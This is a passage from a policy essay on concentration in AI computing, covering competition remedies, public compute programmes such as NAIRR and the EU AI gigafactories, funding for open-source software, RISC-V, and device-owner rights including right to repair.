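The Data Act had an effect before its duties applied. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging data transfer fees to customers who leave entirely, and not only in Europe. But these fees were a small part of the problem for AI developers. At 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data costs $50,000 to $90,000. By comparison, the hypothetical company that considered leaving Nvidia faced $7 million in porting costs, delays and faults. A customer with programs tuned for TPUs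 can take its data and models to Amazon, but still has to adapt the programs. The Data Act therefore helps most with the fourth condition, that programs can move, when the software is already portable.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some switching rules for older contracts covering custom services and for contracts with smaller providers. National authorities enforce the Act, so results may also vary by country.

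### Matching remedies to problems

| Problem | Remedy | Earlier example | Condition it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia would own the main site for open models | Block the merger, or approve it with binding conditions | Nvidia abandoned Arm in 2022 | Programs can move to other makers' machines |
| Customers must buy networking equipment to get enough GPUs | Ban tied sales | China's 2020 conditions on the Mellanox purchase | Each layer is replaceable |
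| CUDA programs depend on closed Nvidia software | Open the interfaces | The EU's 2004 order against Microsoft | Each layer is documented, and programs can move |
| A company supplies its own rivals with an input they need | Separate the businesses | The break-up of AT&T in 1984 | Each layer is replaceable |
| Memory makers agree to restrict supply | Damages and an order to stop | The earlier memory price-fixing cases | People can buy the machine |

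Among competition remedies, requiring companies to open their interfaces has the best record of helping free software. Samba is a free program that lets Linux computers share files and printers with Windows machines, and its developers had to work out by observation how Microsoft's software communicated. After a complaint from Sun Microsystems in 1998, the European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to document how its servers communicated. Microsoft lost its appeal in 2007, and that December the Samba developers gained access to the documentation for a single payment of €10,000.

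A similar order for CUDA could require Nvidia to document how its libraries and driver behave, publish tests, and drop the licence clause that bars translating programs for other chips. ZLUDA and SCALE would then have a firmer legal and technical basis. Nvidia could still keep the source code of its matrix library private.

Breaking up a company can have unexpected effects. Under a 1956 settlement with the US government, AT&T could not sell computers or software as an ordinary business, so it licensed the source code of its Unix operating system cheaply to universities. The 1984 break-up freed AT&T to enter the computer market, and it began selling Unix commercially on much stricter terms. If a court separated CUDA from Nvidia's chip business, the new owner might support AMD's chips, but it would also have to charge for software that Nvidia now gives away. Courts may also be reluctant to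 order a separation. In September 2025, a US judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some search data.

### Delay, investment, security and reach

Competition cases often continue after the products they concern have left the market. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for rebates that rewarded PC makers for avoiding AMD's processors. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2024. Authorities can act faster when they have clear evidence. In 2019 the Commission ordered Broadcom to suspend exclusivity terms in contracts for television and modem chips during its investigation, and a year later Broadcom promised to stop using such terms. Such orders are rare, but they would suit a case about GPU allocations,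 in which rivals lose sales every quarter.

Companies also argue that forced sharing discourages investment. Nvidia might have spent less on CUDA if it had expected to have to open it to competitors. This argument is strong for the source code of Nvidia's carefully tuned libraries. It is weaker for the licence clause restricting translation, because that clause also covers programs that other developers wrote.

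Apple objects to the Digital Markets Act mainly on security grounds. It says that giving other companies access to notifications, for example, could expose private messages, and it has held back some new features in the EU. The risk is real, but Apple also gains when only its own watch works fully with an iPhone, so an authority should ask for evidence of the risk and ask whether a permission setting would reduce it enough.

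Another problem is that authorities usually examine one market at a time. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that they should examine the network of dependencies between chips, cloud contracts, software and access to users. Customers may be able to choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Marciniak concludes that competition enforcement is necessary but has to be combined with interoperability and public research capacity.

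Akimitsu makes the strongest case that competition law will miss the main problem. The most concentrated layers of the AI supply chain are controlled by foreign companies or states, so Akimitsu expects governments to contest them with export controls and industrial policy. Industrial policy could reduce concentration in minerals, at least. Akimitsu finds that deposits are less concentrated than refining wherever data on reserves exist, which suggests that other countries could build refineries.

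In the memory cases, two Korean companies pleaded guilty in the United States, so a foreign headquarters does not by itself protect a company from prosecution there. Competition law is much weaker against a lawful monopoly with no rivals, such as ASML's.

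## Public computing, open standards and rights over one's own machine

Governments can change how people get computing power without taking a company to court. They can buy accelerators for public use, pay programmers to maintain free software, require open interfaces in their own contracts, or pass laws that give owners more control over their devices. So far most of the money has gone into accelerators.

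### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free time on AI computers. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot version in January 2024, and about 900 research teams and educators used it over the next two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). Applications are limited to three pages, and applicants hear back within three months. Recipients must publish their results openly. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a course in which 150 students each need 20 hours on a large GPU. One GPU would take about four months to provide those 3,000 hours.

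The pilot is well suited to courses, but it has few GPUs by industry standards. The government-funded systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 contain 1,360 Nvidia GPUs of the H100 generation and about 2,100 older ones, spread across several sites. xAI's Colossus, a single cluster in Memphis, already had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's hardware was equal to about 5,000 H100s. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 at the time. About 87.5% of the pilot's capacity came from Summit, a supercomputer due to retire that October, and without it the estimate falls to about 600 H100s. The pilot has grown since then, but from a very low base.

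Companies supply part of the pilot's capacity, and they can withdraw it. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would give a million hours on H100s, about what 114 of the chips provide in a year. Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud contributions from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". This supports a 2021 objection by the AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society that a public resource of this kind would depend on the companies it was supposed to counterbalance.

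New public money is coming, though not on the scale of private spending. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR and announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI computing hubs. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, $100 million would buy about 2,500 to 3,300 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

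The EU is planning much larger sites. EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, already oversees 19 "AI factories". These offer free help to small companies, and most are attached to supercomputers. Europe's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and was among the world's ten most powerful systems in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

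In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited companies to bid for up to seven "gigafactories". A group of companies would build and run each one, and the EU and its member states would buy time on it. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides from June, gives these figures, with chips counted as the equivalent number of H100s:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
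| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips per site at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips per site at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Expected EU money per site for expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

Member states would match the EU's contribution, so public funding would total €2 billion for the first phase and €8 billion for the expansion. EuroHPC JU expects private investors to add more than €20 billion. But the expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and the EU has secured only its own €1 billion for the first phase.

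At full size the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents, far more than NAIRR has. But Anthropic alone is buying about 400,000 TPUs, which equal about 920,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion if they are Google's Ironwood chips.

Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners then have up to 18 months to start operating, so few researchers will use a gigafactory before 2028.

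### Whether public money buys the same closed chips

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that the chips for the gigafactories would still come from the United States. According to the June slides, bidders should expect to use European software based on open source and open standards, but they are only encouraged to consider European chips. Bidders may also sign up large international cloud companies as major customers, and those companies could then run their own part of a site. That fits poorly with the project's purpose, which the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) describes as keeping European companies from depending solely on foreign technology.

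Public buyers have chosen more varied hardware in smaller purchases. NAIRR users can try accelerators from Cerebras, Intel, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. This helps with the problem Hooker described, because researchers can test an idea on hardware they could not justify buying. Europe's next top supercomputer, Alice Recoque, will use AMD's accelerators when it arrives in 2027.

People who don't belong to an institution get little from either programme. NAIRR users must belong to an eligible organisation in the United States, which excludes a teenager learning to program at home. Anderson proposes a federal system of 15 to 30 gigawatts that people could also use through public libraries. Anderson gives no price, but at roughly $50 billion a gigawatt, a common industry estimate, the smaller version would cost $750 billion.

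### Public money for shared software

Maintaining software is far cheaper. Lee and colleagues, who found that a few companies increasingly steer llama.cpp, want NSF to fund the upkeep of programs that run and convert AI models. They cite ggml.ai's move to Hugging Face as an example of what happens without lasting funding. NSF already has a grant programme for organisations that maintain open source infrastructure.

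The ten engineers in the earlier estimate for a llama.cpp fork would cost $3 million a year, less than half the yearly budget of NAIRR's new operations centre. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, set up in 2022, pays for similar work on widely used free software, and in 2023 it gave €1 million to GNOME, a desktop for Linux.

The main difficulty is deciding whom to pay. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a grant to llama.cpp's core team would subsidise Nvidia, whose influence worries Lee and colleagues. A funder could instead pay independent programmers to maintain the CPU and Vulkan code, or support projects such as ZLUDA that have lost a sponsor.

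Lee and colleagues also want the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how dependent local AI has become on Hugging Face's file formats and on code written for one manufacturer's chips. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of an offence. Much of the evidence is already public in llama.cpp's code, so the study would be most useful for obtaining information that isn't, such as Nvidia's plans for Hugging Face's default settings. The study would not oblige any company to change those settings.

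Their most ambitious idea is a compatibility rule for open models above a certain size. Anyone releasing one would have to supply tested code for at least one system other than CUDA and scripts that convert the model to standard formats. This would move work from volunteers to the companies that publish models. The burden would probably be small, since a typical model family in llama.cpp has needed only a few changes.

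The rule has three weaknesses as proposed:

- It would apply only to companies that release their models, so a company could avoid it by keeping its model closed.
- A size threshold could exempt the models people run at home. An RTX 5090 holds at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits, so a threshold of 100 billion would miss every model that fits on the card.
- Code for Google's TPUs would satisfy it, although hardly anyone has a TPU at home. Requiring a CPU or Vulkan version would be more useful.

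Lee and colleagues say that the FTC has made comparable rules for other products, but they do not name one.

Anderson proposes spending much more, $10–20 billion a year for a decade, to keep publicly funded open models about one generation behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies already publish models of about that quality at no cost to US taxpayers, but they could stop at any time.

### RISC-V and open compilers

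Governments and companies could also favour hardware with open designs. RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, and chip designers can use it without paying royalties. Free compilers support it, so Linux and much other free software can run on RISC-V processors from different makers.

Tenstorrent's *An open future* (2025) argues for building AI hardware on open standards. Tenstorrent sells accelerators based on RISC-V, so it would profit if buyers agreed. The company argues that each new class of computer, from the minicomputer to the phone, was cheaper and reached more people than the last. It says AI is breaking this pattern because larger models need more silicon and energy, and that a few companies could set the price for everyone else.

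Tenstorrent's concern is only partly justified, and it is stronger as an argument about ownership than about access. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. People can therefore use AI more cheaply, but mostly by renting it.

An open instruction set also doesn't guarantee that owners can run their own firmware or move their software to another company's chip. The GSP on Nvidia's cards is a RISC-V processor, but it accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. Tenstorrent's chips use small RISC-V processors to direct matrix circuits through the company's custom instructions, so a kernel written for those circuits won't run on another company's RISC-V chip. Tenstorrent does publish its software, which lets outsiders study the custom parts and write for them.

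Common compilers and libraries address more of the portability problem. In 2023 Intel, Google, Arm, Qualcomm and other companies founded the UXL Foundation to develop shared accelerator libraries based on SYCL. Nvidia was not a founder, and Nvidia's customers already have fast libraries, so the foundation has to persuade developers to switch while its own libraries are still catching up.

Patents are another obstacle. Tenstorrent notes that programmers rely mainly on copyright, which protects a particular piece of code, while chip designers rely on patents, which can cover an idea however someone implements it. A company that publishes its chip design can still infringe a rival's patent. Tenstorrent wants to build a consortium partly for this reason.

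### Purchasing rules

Large buyers have made computing more open before. IBM did not want to depend on one company for the PC's processor, so Intel licensed its design to AMD in 1982. AMD still makes processors that run the same programs as Intel's.

Government buyers have had mixed results with open standards. In the late 1980s the US government began to require POSIX, a published standard for systems like Unix, in many of its computer purchases. Microsoft responded by adding a POSIX mode to Windows NT. The mode met the requirement but was too limited to run most real programs.

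A contract can prevent this by requiring tests of actual use. For the gigafactories, EuroHPC JU could pick 20 open models and require each to run on two makers' chips at, say, 70% of the best known speed. The June slides list AI benchmarks and technological sovereignty among the award criteria, but not portability. A low price per hour also earns points, which could work against a newer chip maker whose software is less mature.

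Anderson wants US agencies to prefer AI systems that they can modify and run on their own machines, and to justify any purchase of a closed cloud service. Agencies would then have to use weaker models for some jobs. Governments have limited leverage over Nvidia. Even if Nvidia received all of the €30 billion planned for gigafactories, that would be less than a third of its revenue in a single quarter. Smaller chip makers have more reason to accept a government's conditions, because a single contract could pay for much of their software.

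### Device neutrality and the right to repair

Free software groups have concentrated on the devices people own. The Free Software Foundation Europe campaigns for "device neutrality", the principle that owners, not manufacturers, choose what software a device runs. In a 2022 open letter to EU lawmakers, it called for a universal right to install any operating system or program on any device, and asked manufacturers to publish the source code of their drivers. The EU's Digital Markets Act has since granted part of this right for apps on iPhones and Android phones.

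The group had an earlier success with internet routers. Since 2016, German law has let customers connect a router of their choice, although providers had argued that the device was part of their network. In the United States, the Free Software Foundation runs a voluntary scheme that certifies hardware that works with free software alone. The certified products are mostly refurbished laptops and simple accessories, partly because most new computers need closed firmware.

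A right to install another operating system would not be enough without documentation. Apple lets Mac owners install one, but volunteers had to work out how the hardware operated before they could write Linux drivers for it. The drivers the open letter asks for would matter as much as the unlocked device.

Repair laws have advanced further than device neutrality. Anderson lists statutes in New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon and Colorado, and an EU directive that member states had to put into law by July 2026. Oregon was the first US state to ban "parts pairing", in which software rejects replacement parts the manufacturer has not approved. None of the state laws includes a right to install another operating system. The EU directive, as adopted, covers phones and tablets but not PCs.

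Repair could matter for local AI because memory is the main limit. Workshops in China have doubled the memory of RTX 4090 graphics cards from 24 GB to 48 GB and sold them. Ordinary repairers could do this more easily if Nvidia published circuit diagrams and supplied firmware that accepted larger memory chips. Owners would want this because they could then use cheap gaming cards in place of Nvidia's professional ones, and Nvidia would object for the same reason.

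Anderson would add two protections against manufacturers that abandon their products. Companies could not remotely disable a feature that worked when they sold the device, except for safety or legal reasons. They would also have to deposit with a third party the software their devices depend on. Anderson's examples include Car Thing, a music player for cars that Spotify shut down in 2024.

### A guarantee of local computation

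Anderson's most original proposal would require general-purpose devices sold in the United States, from phones to car computers, to offer a local version of every consumer AI feature that does not need remote data. People could search their own files, summarise a document or draft a letter without sending anything to a company's server. The local version could be worse than the cloud version, but it would have to be useful and easy to select. Anderson compares the requirement to the 1970s rules that let Americans connect their own telephones to the network.

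Many devices could already comply. A model of 3 billion parameters, about the size of the one Apple runs on its phones, needs 1.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Recent phones can handle that, but many smart speakers can't, so their manufacturers would have to add scarce memory or remove the feature.

The harder problem is that Anderson's guarantee does not let owners choose the model. Apple could satisfy it with its own closed model on a locked iPhone. A company could also make its local version so poor that nearly everyone chooses the cloud, and a regulator would struggle to prove this was deliberate. A rule that let owners substitute another model, such as one running in llama.cpp, would be easier to enforce, because outsiders could provide a good model if the manufacturer didn't. The translation program's owner could then use the adapted model in the phone's ordinary translation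 feature.

### What the proposals would do for each condition

| Proposal | People can buy the machine | Its owner decides what runs on it | Each layer is documented and replaceable | Programs can move to other makers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | No; people get time on a shared machine | No; the operator sets the terms | Only if contracts require it | Partly, if sites use several makers' chips |
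| Public money for software | No | No | Yes, for the layers above the driver | Yes |
| Open hardware and purchasing rules | Slightly, if new makers sell to individuals | Only if makers leave firmware unlocked | Yes, where contracts or makers provide it | Partly |
| Owners' rights | Slightly, because old machines last longer | Yes | Partly, if makers must publish drivers | Little |

None of these proposals would restore the first condition, that people can buy the machine. Tenstorrent comes closest to helping. In April 2025 it began selling an accelerator card with 32 GB of memory for about $1,300, far less than an RTX 5090, but it buys memory in the same tight market as everyone else.

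Public computing could make the shortage slightly worse. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so the equivalent of 600,000 of them would need about 48 million GB. Micron estimates that this memory takes three times as much silicon per gigabyte as standard PC memory, so the same wafers could have supplied 144 million GB of PC memory, enough for nine million PCs with 16 GB each. PC makers sell well over 200 million machines a year, so the effect would be small.

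More memory factories would help most, and governments subsidise them. In December 2024 the United States awarded Micron up to $6.2 billion for new factories. A year later Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its brand for selling memory directly to consumers, because AI data centres needed the supply.
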